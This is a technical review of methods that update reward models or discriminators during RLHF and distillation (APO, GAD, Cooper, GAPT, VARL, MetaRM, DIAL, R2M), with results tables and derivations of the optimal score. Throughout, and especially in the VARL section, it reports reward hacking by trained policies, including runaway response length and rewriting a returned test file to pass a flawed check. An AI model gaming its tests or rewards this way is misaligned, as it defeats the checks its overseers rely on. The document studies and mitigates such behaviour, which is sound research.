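Before this training, Alpaca scored 0.922 on the HH grader and Alpaca-2 scored 0.989. APO added between 0.04 and 0.21 points on that grader, which corresponds to winning 51% to 55% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. With the baseline reward model, switching the policy method from rejection sampling to DPO added much more, 0.64 points for Alpaca and 0.69 for Alpaca-2.

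GPT-4 compared each trained version of Alpaca-2 with the model it started from. APO raised the win rate from 62.8% to 69.6% for RRHF and from 68.9% to 74.2% for DPO. The share of losses hardly changed, so the extra wins came almost entirely from comparisons that had been ties. APO made no real difference for rejection sampling, where wins went from 35.8% to 36.4% and losses from 20.9% to 21.4%.

None of the judges is fully independent. GPT-4 wrote most of the references, so a policy that learns GPT-4's style from the reward model may do better in GPT-4's evaluation for that reason alone. The paper reports that people also favoured the APO policies, but a sample of 100 prompts has a margin of error of about ten points, which is larger than the differences in GPT-4's evaluation.

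The two graders and every APO reward model started from LLaMA-7B, and the graders' training data included the 20,000 comparisons used to train the APO reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with a common pretraining run share many of their errors. A policy that exploited a shared error would also get a higher score from the graders. The HH grader scores Alpaca-2 trained with DPO and APO above LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta's own RLHF-trained model (2.085 to 1.961), but the mixed grader scores it below (2.633 to 2.801).

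### Was it the updating that helped?

Only rejection sampling ran for more than one round, because computing power was limited. Over three rounds, APO's lead over ordinary rejection sampling visibly grew. This is the paper's best evidence for repeated updates, but the APO reward model was also trained on 20,000 GPT-4 reference answers as well as being retrained every round. Ordinary rejection sampling used the baseline reward model, which never trained on GPT-4 answers. A third run with the first-round APO reward model frozen throughout would have separated the value of the reference answers from the value of the updates, but the paper doesn't report one.

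One detail in its results suggests that the updating may have mattered less than the references. According to the labels in the results table, the two RRHF policies, Alpaca and Alpaca-2, each trained against the reward model built on the other's samples. Alpaca with RRHF still had the largest gain of the six on the HH grader. If the labels are right, a reward model can help a policy whose responses it has never trained on. But the two starting models were closely related and fine-tuned on the same data, so their samples may have been nearly interchangeable.

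The experiments also gave the policy little opportunity to exploit the reward model. Picking the best of four responses changes a policy only slightly in each round, and the researchers did not try PPO, which can change it much more. After one round, both graders found that every policy trained with the baseline reward model had improved, so there was no visible reward hacking for APO to prevent. The first-round results suggest that APO produced a somewhat better reward model to train against, but they don't show that it keeps a policy from exploiting the reward model.

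None of these figures comes with a measure of variation between repeated training runs. That variation alone could explain the smallest gains, such as 0.036 points for Alpaca-2 with rejection sampling.

### GPT-4's answers as outside supervision

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* says in its abstract that the reward model can adapt "without any additional annotation". The description published with its code says more precisely "without additional preference annotation". No one had to compare new responses, but a much stronger model had answered 20,000 prompts before the first round, and the baseline had no access to those answers.

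The researchers also tried the obvious alternative, fine-tuning the policy directly on the references. Alpaca then scored 1.670 on the HH grader and 2.179 on the mixed one, better than rejection sampling or RRHF achieved in one round, even with APO. Alpaca-2 reached 1.696 and 2.310, but RRHF with APO scored higher on the HH grader and almost the same on the mixed one.

DPO beat direct fine-tuning with both starting models. The researchers take the higher scores of RRHF and DPO as a sign that references can help more in APO than in fine-tuning. The scores don't establish this, because DPO was already ahead with the baseline reward model, which used no references, and it also had the 66,000 extra prompts to learn from. A closer test would be to fine-tune on the references first, then run DPO with the baseline reward model, and compare the result with DPO under APO. Another would be to use the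 same 20,000 requests to have GPT-4 judge pairs of the policy's own responses. The paper includes neither test, so it remains unclear whether training the two models against each other is the best use of a stronger model's answers.

### What the ablations isolate

The ablations measure the reward model's accuracy on the same HH test set. These are the first-round results:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
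|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| Full APO | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| APO without the human comparisons | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| APO with the raw score difference as its loss | 63.9% | 0.067 |
| Human comparisons only, with continued training | 63.5% | 0.041 |
| APO, continued from a checkpoint | 64.2% | 0.057 |

Removing the human comparisons did by far the most damage, lowering accuracy by ten points. Without them, the reward model learned only to score GPT-4's answers and the stock refusals above Alpaca's responses. Guessing would give 50%, so the features that separate those references from Alpaca's responses were a poor guide to which of two replies a person prefers. This is the clearest result in the paper, and the fall is far too large to be explained by the size of the test set.

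Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with the raw score difference lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and doubled the calibration error. This is expected, because the raw difference does not limit how far apart the scores can move.

The run without references or policy samples only continued training on the human comparisons, which tests whether the full method did better just because it had more updates. That appears not to be the reason, since the extra training added only half a point. However, this run continued from an existing checkpoint, while the full APO reward model started again from LLaMA-7B. A closer comparison is with the APO reward model that also continued from a checkpoint, presumably the baseline. The two differ by only 0.6 points on the test set and 1.0 on the validation set.

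The new pairs seem to have helped much more when the reward model was trained on them and the human comparisons together from the start than when they were added later. The reason is unclear. The continued model went through the human comparisons a second time and may have begun to memorise them, or the difference may be chance, since each result comes from a single run.

### Retraining from scratch or continuing from a checkpoint

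The ablation that continues from a checkpoint ran for all three rounds, alongside the main version, which retrains from LLaMA-7B each time:

| Round | Retrained: accuracy | Retrained: calibration error | Continued: accuracy | Continued: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 0.033 | 64.2% | 0.057 |
| 2 | 67.1% | 0.025 | 63.6% | 0.087 |
| 3 | 67.6% | 0.031 | 64.2% | 0.093 |

Retraining is better on these measures in every round. But in the second round, rejection sampling with the continued reward model produced the policy with the highest average score, ahead of ordinary rejection sampling and the main version of APO. In the third round, the continued reward model failed to align the policy at all.

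The paper mentions the failure together with the high calibration error, but calibration can't fully explain it, because rejection sampling depends only on which of four responses scores highest. Held-out accuracy doesn't explain the failure either, and monitoring it alone would have given no warning, because the continued model was slightly more accurate in round three, when it failed, than in round two, when it led. It was also more accurate than the baseline, which had trained policies without trouble. The model probably misranked the policy's current responses, which no test on the HH comparisons would reveal.

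Repeated training on the same data may have caused it. If the continued model started from the baseline, then by the third round it had made four passes through the same 20,000 human comparisons and three through the same references, while each retrained model had made one pass through each. Retraining took no more compute here, since both versions needed one pass per round.

Restarting the reward model each round has its own weakness, which three rounds were too few to expose. A reward model that starts afresh in round three trains only on samples from the latest policy. If the policy returned to a behavior from round one, this reward model would have no record that the behavior had been a problem. That information could be kept in either the weights or the data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a study of RLHF with new preference data in each round, treats these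 as separate design choices that serve the same purpose. The continued version of APO kept the weights and discarded the old samples, and the main version kept neither. An obvious third option would have been to train a fresh reward model on the samples from all rounds.

Retraining the reward model from scratch becomes impractical when it has to change every few policy updates, so later adversarial methods usually keep training one network and replay old data to it. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), half of each discriminator batch comes from the policy's most recent responses and half from a store of earlier ones, to limit forgetting and keep the two models from cycling. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also stores old examples. It updates the discriminator several times per policy update and caps the size of the reward,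 on the grounds that an undertrained discriminator gives a noisy signal that a policy can exploit. Neither paper tests APO, in which human comparisons constrain the reward model.

### Later uses

Nobody seems to have independently replicated APO's experiments or repeated them with a current model. Others have adapted the idea, including RIVAL, which uses a version of it for subtitle translation. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also adapts both models together. The closest descendant is probably the method in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025). It uses APO's loss on pairs of reference and sampled answers, with a teacher model providing the references, and adds the online reinforcement learning that the 2023 experiments lacked.

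## Updating the reward model during reinforcement learning

APO updates its reward model once per round, after the policy has trained on about 66,000 prompts. That pace suited rejection sampling, but online reinforcement learning moves the policy much further. At 256 prompts per update, 66,000 prompts would last about 260 policy updates, and in recent experiments policies have exploited a frozen reward model after only 120 to 300. Similarly, in *CoRe* (2026), a video generator moved within a few hundred updates to outputs that its fixed reward model scored uniformly high, whatever their quality.

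Newer methods therefore update the reward model after every policy update or every few. This gives the policy less time to exploit an error, but the reward model then learns from a small batch of recent responses at a time. Each batch needs some trusted signal about which responses are good. The two models also have to learn at compatible speeds.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Distillation trains a small "student" language model to reproduce the abilities of a larger "teacher". If the teacher is a commercial model, the student's developers usually see only its text, so the standard method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, published by a Microsoft team in November 2025, adds an adversarial stage after the fine-tuning and calls the result Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The student is the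 policy, the teacher's answers are the reference responses, and a discriminator $D$ serves as the reward model:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})-D(x,y)\big)\big],\qquad y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$$

GAD trains its discriminator with the same Bradley-Terry loss that APO applies to its new pairs. It has no second term for human comparisons, so the discriminator's score measures only how much a response resembles the teacher's. That is acceptable in distillation, where the goal is to resemble the teacher, but in APO, removing the human comparisons did more damage than any other change.

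Training starts with a warm-up of one pass through the data. The student learns to imitate the teacher's answers, while the discriminator learns to score those answers above the student's. The discriminator begins as a copy of the student with a new output layer that produces a score. Each step of the adversarial stage then goes as follows:

1. The student samples eight answers to each of 256 prompts.
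2. The discriminator scores them, and GRPO makes the answers that beat their group's average more probable.
3. The discriminator trains on about 2,000 new pairs, in which each of the eight answers loses to the teacher's answer to the same prompt.

GRPO suits a reward model that keeps changing. It converts the score $r_i$ of each answer into an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

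If a discriminator update adds ten points to every score, or doubles the distances between them, the advantages stay the same. An update affects the student only if it changes the order or relative spacing of the eight answers' scores.

The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The students were five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o then scored the students' answers against its own. The largest student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning alone and 52.1 after GAD, while the teacher scored 51.7. GAD beat fine-tuning for all five students on all four test sets. In almost every human comparison with the starting and fine-tuned models, the GAD-trained models won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

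### The frozen discriminator

The Microsoft team also trained a student against a frozen discriminator. They fine-tuned the student for one pass, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes, and then used that discriminator as a fixed reward. By about step 300, the student's answers had begun to grow, eventually reaching as many as 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers to the test prompts averaged 329. The paper reports that training with an updated discriminator stayed stable for thousands of steps, though a full run lasted only about 2,400 steps, roughly a third of them warm-up.

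Too little initial training is unlikely to explain the failure, because the frozen discriminator had trained for two full passes on this student's answers. PARED's run with frozen discriminators failed in the same way, with runaway response length. Because the policy exploited length in both experiments, they are weaker evidence about exploits that are harder for a discriminator to detect than length.

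How the team chose its final models makes the word "stable" harder to interpret. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose response length was "within an acceptable range". The paper does not define this range. Filtering by length excludes checkpoints that show the kind of failure the method should prevent. This affects the headline scores, but it should not affect the comparison with a frozen reward model, because that comparison tracks response length throughout training.

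Even the selected students wrote long answers. The 14-billion-parameter student averaged 439 tokens on the LMSYS-Chat test prompts, compared with 322 before training and 319 after fine-tuning alone. The other four students' answers also grew by 11% to 29%. If GPT-4o gives longer answers higher scores, as many automated judges do, part of GAD's lead over fine-tuning may come from length.

### Warm-up, loss and size

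The ablations in the GAD paper changed one part of the method at a time. These are the GPT-4o scores:

| Student | Training | LMSYS-Chat | Average of other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 7B | Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7B | GAD without student warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7B | GAD without discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 7B | GAD with a 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
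| 3B | Fine-tuning only | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| 3B | Full GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3B | GAD with cross-entropy loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 3B | GAD with a 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |

Without the discriminator's warm-up, the student performed slightly worse than one that had only been fine-tuned. An untrained discriminator gives scores close to noise, and GRPO amplifies that noise because it divides by the standard deviation even when the eight scores hardly differ. Skipping the student's warm-up did less harm. The researchers attribute that harm to the discriminator easily telling the two models' answers apart early in training.

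A larger discriminator did not help either student, and it lowered the smaller student's score by about a point. This fits a long-standing concern about GANs that an overly strong discriminator leaves the generator with little to learn from. But the differences are small, and the scores are reported without any measure of variation between runs.

The cross-entropy loss, which ordinary GANs use, trains the discriminator to classify each answer separately as the teacher's or the student's. In the Bradley-Terry loss, differences between prompts cancel out, which is probably part of why it worked better.

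### Cooper: positives from a rule

GAD's labels, like APO's, become less reliable as the policy's responses approach the references in quality. When a problem has a known answer, a program can check which responses are correct. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used such checks to update a reward model while training small language models on mathematics.

A program that checks answers could provide the reward itself, but such programs miss many correct answers. Math-Verify, the one used here, extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the key. On a benchmark of mathematical responses, it accepted 360, of which 345 (96%) were correct, but it missed 37% of the 549 correct responses, mostly because of unusual formatting. Cooper's more flexible reward model reads the question, the answer key and the response, and estimates the probability that the response is correct.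 Before reinforcement learning, its accuracy on the same benchmark was 89.4%, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

At every training step, the policy samples 16 responses per question and GRPO trains it on the reward model's scores. The reward model then trains on one new pair per question, under the Bradley-Terry loss:

- The preferred response is a random choice from the policy's responses that Math-Verify accepts.
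- The rejected response is a rewrite of the preferred one. An assistant language model, in this case a copy of the starting policy, changes the reasoning so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify accepts the rewrite, the assistant tries again.

If the policy has no accepted response to a question, the reward model skips that question.

The check on the rejected responses is weaker than the check on the preferred ones. Math-Verify marked 738 benchmark responses wrong, but 204 of them (28%) were correct. A rewrite that kept the right answer in an odd format could therefore pass the check. The instruction to produce a wrong answer makes this less common, but the 96% figure applies only to the preferred responses.

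Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 problems and tested them on five benchmarks. Average accuracy was:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(These are the averages of the five published scores. The paper prints 38.9% for Qwen with the frozen reward model, which does not match them.)

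Around step 120, the frozen reward model's average score jumped to nearly 1.0, while the Qwen policy's accuracy on one benchmark, MATH500, fell from 58% to below 52% and eventually finished at 29.7%. Under Cooper, the average score stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. This is the largest measured difference between a frozen and an updated reward model in any of these experiments, and unlike GAD's comparison, it is measured by correct answers rather than length.

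Updating the reward model made a learned reward safe to use, but with each policy, Cooper scored only half a point higher than Math-Verify alone, which is a free rule-based program. Cooper might have a larger advantage on tasks where correct answers take many forms and a rule misses more of them.

Cooper stopped the exploitation, which is somewhat surprising because the policy's bad responses never enter the reward model's training data. In APO and GAD, a response that exploits the reward model soon becomes a rejected example, whereas Cooper's rejected examples are all rewrites of correct responses. The two responses in each pair share most of their wording and differ mainly in whether the answer is right, so the updates probably make the score depend more on correctness for responses in the policy's current style. An exploit that appeared only in wrong responses could go uncorrected for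 longer.

Hong and colleagues also tracked the reward model's accuracy on the fixed benchmark, which stayed around 89.7% throughout training. This is good evidence that the updates did no damage, but weak evidence that the updated model resists exploitation, since the policy exploited the frozen reward model when its accuracy was almost the same.

### Adding a discriminator to another reward

In GAD the discriminator provides the whole reward, but a discriminator can also restrain a policy trained mainly on another reward. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade et al., 2025) tries this with a system that plays chords to a live melody without knowing which notes come next. The system's main reward came from learned models of how well chords and melody fit together. A policy trained on that reward alone learned to repeat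 a few simple chords that go with almost anything. One musician complained that an earlier system of this kind "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

The method, GAPT, adds a discriminator that sees only the chords and learns to distinguish the policy's sequences from those in real songs. The policy receives $-\log(1-D(y))$ on top of its other rewards, where $D(y)$ is the estimated probability that the chords are real. With three training runs per setting, the discriminator raised a standard diversity measure from 20.9 to 25.5, compared with 27.9 for real songs. Harmony, the share of time in which the melody note belongs to the chord, did not fall (0.477 without the discriminator, 0.497 with it). Replacing PPO with a version of GRPO gave a similar result.

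Twelve experienced musicians also played with three versions of the system. They gave GAPT the highest average rating on all three questions, and rated it significantly higher than the earlier system for speed of adaptation and their sense of control. But the earlier system also differed in its training data and some other settings, and the musicians did not play with the version that lacked only the discriminator.

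GAPT also has a few hand-written penalties, for example for invalid output or a chord repeated too many times. When Wu and colleagues removed them all in an ablation, the policy learned to produce invalid sequences, even though the discriminator was still in place and real songs contain no such sequences. The rewards are added together, so a policy can offset a low realism reward with larger gains from the other rewards.

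Multiplying the rewards closes this loophole. *Right in the Right Way* describes such a method, VARL, for tasks that have an automatic pass-or-fail check:

$$R(x,y)=\mathbf{1}[y\text{ passes}]\times D(\phi(y),x)$$

Here $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input features, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that the response is one of the demonstrations. A response that fails gets zero reward however natural it looks, and one that passes gets little reward if $D$ is low. If the reward used the log-odds $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ instead of $D$, a correct response with $D < 1/2$ would get a negative reward, so the policy would get a higher reward for failing.

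The most relevant of the paper's three experiments uses a deliberately flawed check. The policy must write a small program that solves an arithmetic puzzle and return it with the file of tests. The check runs the returned tests, so the policy can pass by rewriting them. Ordinary reinforcement learning on this check quickly led to cheating, and the cheating rate stayed above 96% at each of three KL penalty weights, including zero. With VARL the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, almost as high as with a check without the flaw.

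Cheating did begin under VARL, at around step 30, and then fell back to nearly zero. The researchers suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise cheating once it became common. The arithmetic supports this. A perfect discriminator gives

$$D^*=\frac{\rho}{\rho+\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is how often a feature occurs in the demonstrations and $\pi$ how often it occurs in the policy's passing responses. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated. If half of the policy's passing responses cheat, a cheating response earns 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, while an honest one earns 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64.

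By the same formula, the penalty would disappear once cheating fell to 10%. The actual rate was far lower, so the discriminator must have used other differences too, or lagged behind the policy. Demonstrations with more cheating might well have given a worse result.

In the other two experiments, the discriminator preserved style. In the bug-fixing experiment, a policy trained only to pass unit tests learned to rewrite whole programs, while VARL matched its accuracy with edits about as small as a human programmer's. In the short-story experiment, a language model compared each story with a human-written one, and VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%. Plain reinforcement learning scored slightly higher, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human-written ones.

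For the stories, the discriminator read a short description of each one's plot, style and tone. When it read the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. A discriminator can still use a shortcut when it is updated, and the updates can turn a steady drift into an oscillation, as in the two-number example of APO's game. The researchers acknowledge that their engineering effort reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

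### Pacing the two models

GAD updates both models at every step and relies on the warm-up and their equal size to keep them balanced. VARL and GAPT limit the discriminator when it becomes too strong relative to the policy. VARL first trains its discriminator alone for 20 steps. It then updates the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%, and trains it partly on stored older responses.

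GAPT first updates the discriminator once every five policy updates. After 200 policy updates, it updates the discriminator only when the policy's average realism reward over the last three updates exceeds 1.0. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to $D$ = 0.63, which means the discriminator scores the policy's chords as more likely real than generated. In a run of 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator trained 40 times during the first 200 and 27 times during the remaining 800, or about once every 30 policy updates.

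These counts are hard to compare across papers. GAPT makes 67 updates of eight gradient steps each, and its discriminator's peak learning rate is 180 times its policy's. VARL uses the same learning rate for both models. A discriminator trained rarely but in large steps may adapt to changes in the policy as well as one trained constantly in small steps.

Comparisons with frozen reward models do not show how often to update, because they only contrast frequent updates with none. Updating when the discriminator's accuracy falls below a threshold ties the schedule to the policy's progress, but it can miss a rare exploit. If 5% of responses share a new exploit and the discriminator misjudges all of them, its accuracy barely changes, so the exploit has to spread before it triggers an update.

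### Adapting without reference responses

Several methods need no reference responses. They adapt the reward model using only the original human comparisons and the policy's unlabelled responses.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, started from an observation about frozen reward models. As the policy trains, the scores of its different responses to one prompt move closer together, so the reward model distinguishes them less and less. MetaRM retrains the reward model once per round to separate them again. Let $J$ be a measure of how far apart the scores of the policy's responses are, and $L$ the Bradley-Terry loss on the human pairs. Each training step first moves the parameters $\theta$ a little way in the direction that increases $J$, then calculates the gradient of $L$ at that new point and applies it to the original parameters:

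$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,\nabla J(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\nabla L(\theta')$$

For small $\eta$, the loss at the shifted point is roughly $L(\theta)+\eta\,\nabla L\cdot\nabla J$. The second term is lowest where a step that improves the fit to the human pairs also spreads out the scores of the policy's responses. The human pairs still determine which responses should score higher, and the policy's responses affect only what the reward model learns from those pairs.

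With a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, GPT-4's preference for the trained policy over its starting point on helpfulness rose from 39% in the first round to 62% in the second and 73% in the third, then fell to 67% in the fourth. The preference also peaked in the third round on harmlessness, and in the fourth on summarisation. Human judgements followed nearly the same pattern. The gains may have ended because widening the differences between scores does not necessarily make them more accurate. In the egg-boiling example, the frozen reward model already scores the padded answer clearly higher than the others, when it should score it lower.

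*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, which trains a critic to distinguish the reward model's internal representations of the human-judged responses from those of the policy's current responses. The reward model is trained to make the two indistinguishable while still fitting the human pairs, so that what it learned from those pairs carries over to the policy's responses. The adversary's purpose is nearly the opposite of that in GAD, which penalises the policy for differing from the references.

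Wu and Choudhury prove that the reward model's error on the policy's responses is at most its error on the human-judged data plus $\tfrac{K}{2}W_1$, where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets and $K$ limits how quickly the score can change. They acknowledge that, in practice, representations can match in the wrong way. If the policy has picked up a new habit, hiding it from the reward model stops the score from rewarding the habit, but also from penalising it.

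Most of their experiments concern other kinds of transfer, such as from English to Korean. In their one small reinforcement learning experiment, a two-billion-parameter policy learned from 227 prompts when to refuse a request and when to comply, for example with a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Over three runs, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts when the reward model was adapted after each pass of PPO than when it was frozen. To limit instability, Wu and Choudhury halved the learning rates every five passes. The same schedule did not help the baseline with the frozen reward model.

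*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which updates the reward model at every step and limits the computation by training only a small part of it. That part combines the reward model's representation of a response with the policy's internal activations for the same response. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. An extra loss term pushes the scores within each group of responses further apart.

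On AlpacaEval 2, R2M raised length-adjusted win rates by 2.9 to 6.1 points over the same training with a frozen reward model. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. Although the reward model trains on its own labels, Huang and colleagues argue that it gains new information from the policy's activations, which correlate with human preferences. A control experiment supports this explanation. When they updated only the output layer on self-labelled pairs, without the activations, chat results improved slightly, but the win rate on summaries fell from 75.3% with a frozen reward model to 66.9%.

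Labels of this kind cannot correct a confident mistake. In the egg example, the padded answer has the highest score, so R2M would label it as preferred in every pair that included it. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites another method, URPO, as evidence that purely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable evaluator, and concludes that outside human preference data is still necessary. R2M starts from a reward model trained on a large preference dataset, so it doesn't rely purely on self-generated rewards.

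The reward can also be changed without retraining the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model reads a sample of the policy's responses every few steps and describes any exploit it finds as a written penalty. A judge checks later responses for that behaviour. People can read the penalties, unlike a change in weights, but the method catches only exploits that a language model can recognise and describe.

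### The methods side by side

| Method | Preferred examples | Rejected examples | Reward model updates | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO | GPT-4 answers and human-preferred replies | Policy responses and human-rejected replies | Once per round | Up to three rounds of rejection sampling |
| GAD | Teacher's answers | Policy responses | Every step | Frozen discriminator exploited after about 300 steps |
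| Cooper | Policy responses that pass a rule | Rewrites with a wrong answer | Every step | 58% accuracy, against 29% with a frozen reward model |
| GAPT | Chords from real songs | Policy's chords | Every fifth step, then only when the policy catches up | Diversity of 25.5, against 20.9 without a discriminator |
| VARL | Demonstrations | Policy responses that pass the check | When accuracy is below 80% | 1% cheating, against over 96% without a discriminator |
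| MetaRM | Human-preferred replies | Human-rejected replies | Once per round | Win rates rise for three or four rounds |
| DIAL | Human-preferred replies | Human-rejected replies | After each pass of PPO | Faster learning than with a frozen reward model, on 227 prompts |
| R2M | Policy's highest-scoring response | Policy's lowest-scoring response | Every step | Gains of 2.9 to 6.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 |

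MetaRM and DIAL also use the policy's responses, but without labelling them as good or bad.

GAD, Cooper and DIAL test updating most directly, because each compares an updated reward model with a frozen one. GAPT and VARL mainly compare their results with a policy trained without a discriminator, so the gain could come from the real songs and the demonstrations as much as from the updates. R2M changes the reward model's inputs as well as its update schedule, so its results don't isolate the effect of updating either.

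APO trains its reward model on both reference responses and human preference pairs, which none of the seven newer methods does. GAD and VARL use references but lack the human pairs that would keep the score tied to preferences. MetaRM and DIAL train on human pairs, but they have no trusted responses to compare with the policy's new ones.

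## What the updated reward model learns and why its target moves

GAD and VARL train their discriminators only on reference responses and policy samples, without human comparisons. For such training, the optimal score has an exact formula that does not include quality. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula for the Bradley-Terry loss and uses it to explain a weakness of training the reward model only on the policy's latest responses.

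### The best possible score

Let $P_{\mathrm{gold}}(y\mid x)$ be how often a response appears among the references for a prompt, and $q(y\mid x)$ how often it appears among the samples that serve as rejected responses. If the reward model can give any response any score, the loss is lowest at

$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{P_{\mathrm{gold}}(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ can differ between prompts, but it cancels in the score gap and in GRPO's advantages. A response therefore scores well if it is more common among the references than among the samples.

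The proof takes one prompt with a finite number of possible responses, each of which has some chance of appearing in both sets. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the two frequencies of response $i$. A training pair has $i$ as the reference and $j$ as the sample with probability $p_iq_j$, and the other way round with probability $p_jq_i$. If $d$ is the score of $i$ minus the score of $j$, these pairs add

$$-\,p_iq_j\log\sigma(d)\;-\;p_jq_i\log\sigma(-d)$$

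to the loss. This expression is convex in $d$, and it is lowest when $\sigma(d)$ equals the share of these pairs in which $i$ is the reference. That gives

$$d=\log\frac{p_iq_j}{p_jq_i}=\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}-\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Setting every score to $\log(p_i/q_i)$ plus the same constant produces this difference for all pairs of responses, so it minimises the whole loss. Any scores not of this form give a higher loss.

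Ma and colleagues give an example with two possible responses, A and B. The reference is A 80% of the time, but the policy gives A only 20% of the time. A is therefore the reference and B the sample in 64% of training pairs, and the reverse is true in 4%. In the other 32%, the two responses are the same, so their scores don't affect the loss. When the responses differ, the odds that A is the reference are 16 to 1, so the ideal score for A is log 16, or about 2.77, higher than the score for B. This would be true even if B were the better answer.

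An ordinary discriminator learns the same thing, since the log-odds of its ideal output are also $\log(P_{\mathrm{gold}}/q)$. Real reward models don't reach this ideal, because a long response almost never appears twice and the model has to generalise. In practice, it learns which features are more common in the references than in the samples.

### Imitation and its limits

When the samples come from the current policy $\pi$, the formula makes the policy step imitate $P_{\mathrm{gold}}$. Suppose the KL penalty has β = 1 and measures distance from the current policy. The exact solution multiplies the policy's probabilities by $P_{\mathrm{gold}}/\pi$, which cancels the old probabilities and leaves $P_{\mathrm{gold}}$ as the new policy. In the example, this step takes the policy from 20% A to 80% A. The ideal score is then the same for both responses, so another step would not change the policy.

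Under the ideal score, the score gap equals the KL divergence from the references to the policy plus the KL divergence from the policy to the references. This sum is 1.66 at the start of the example and zero at the end.

In practice, the signal becomes noisy before it disappears. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, in which one language model acts as both the policy and a critic that tries to identify the expert's answers. Once the policy matches the expert, a critic that judges one answer at a time can only guess, so the policy's reward becomes random. RARO and VARL both omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would amplify this noise.

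RARO's critic instead compares the expert's answer with the policy's and can declare a tie. It receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and, in the best setting tested, 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward when the critic's chance of picking correctly is below 55%. The policy receives 0.6 for a tie, rather than 0 or 1 at random. On mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 41.3% accuracy with the tie option and 38.6% without it. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

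Many policies never get close enough for the fading signal to matter. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's about 90% of the time on average during adversarial training.

The problem is more serious when the policy becomes better than its references, because the reference is the preferred response in every pair. Suppose the policy finds a better kind of answer that makes up 20% of its responses but only 1% of the references. The ideal score for that kind is log(0.01/0.2), or −3.0. A mediocre kind that makes up 30% of the policy's responses and 50% of the references gets +0.5. The policy step then replaces better answers with mediocre ones.

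Reference responses can be worse than the policy's, as happened with the Reddit summaries in the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the largest student slightly outscored its teacher, though perhaps only because its answers were longer. The discriminator would still have been trained to rate every one of those answers below the teacher's.

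RARO trains a policy to imitate an expert's answers, but its critic evaluates only the final answers, so the policy can develop reasoning that the demonstrations do not contain. On a puzzle that asks for four numbers to be combined to make 24, Cai and colleagues report 54.4% accuracy for RARO, compared with 40.7% for fine-tuning on the same expert answers and 57.7% for reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. Imitation works well here because an answer that matches the expert's is also correct. In poetry, which has no automatic checker, their largest policy won 25% of comparisons with the expert poems, compared with 5.9% for fine-tuning.

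### Marks of origin

The ratio in the formula reflects every difference between references and samples, including length, formatting and frequently used phrases. A real reward model is likely to learn the easiest differences first, and these may show who wrote a response but not whether it is good.

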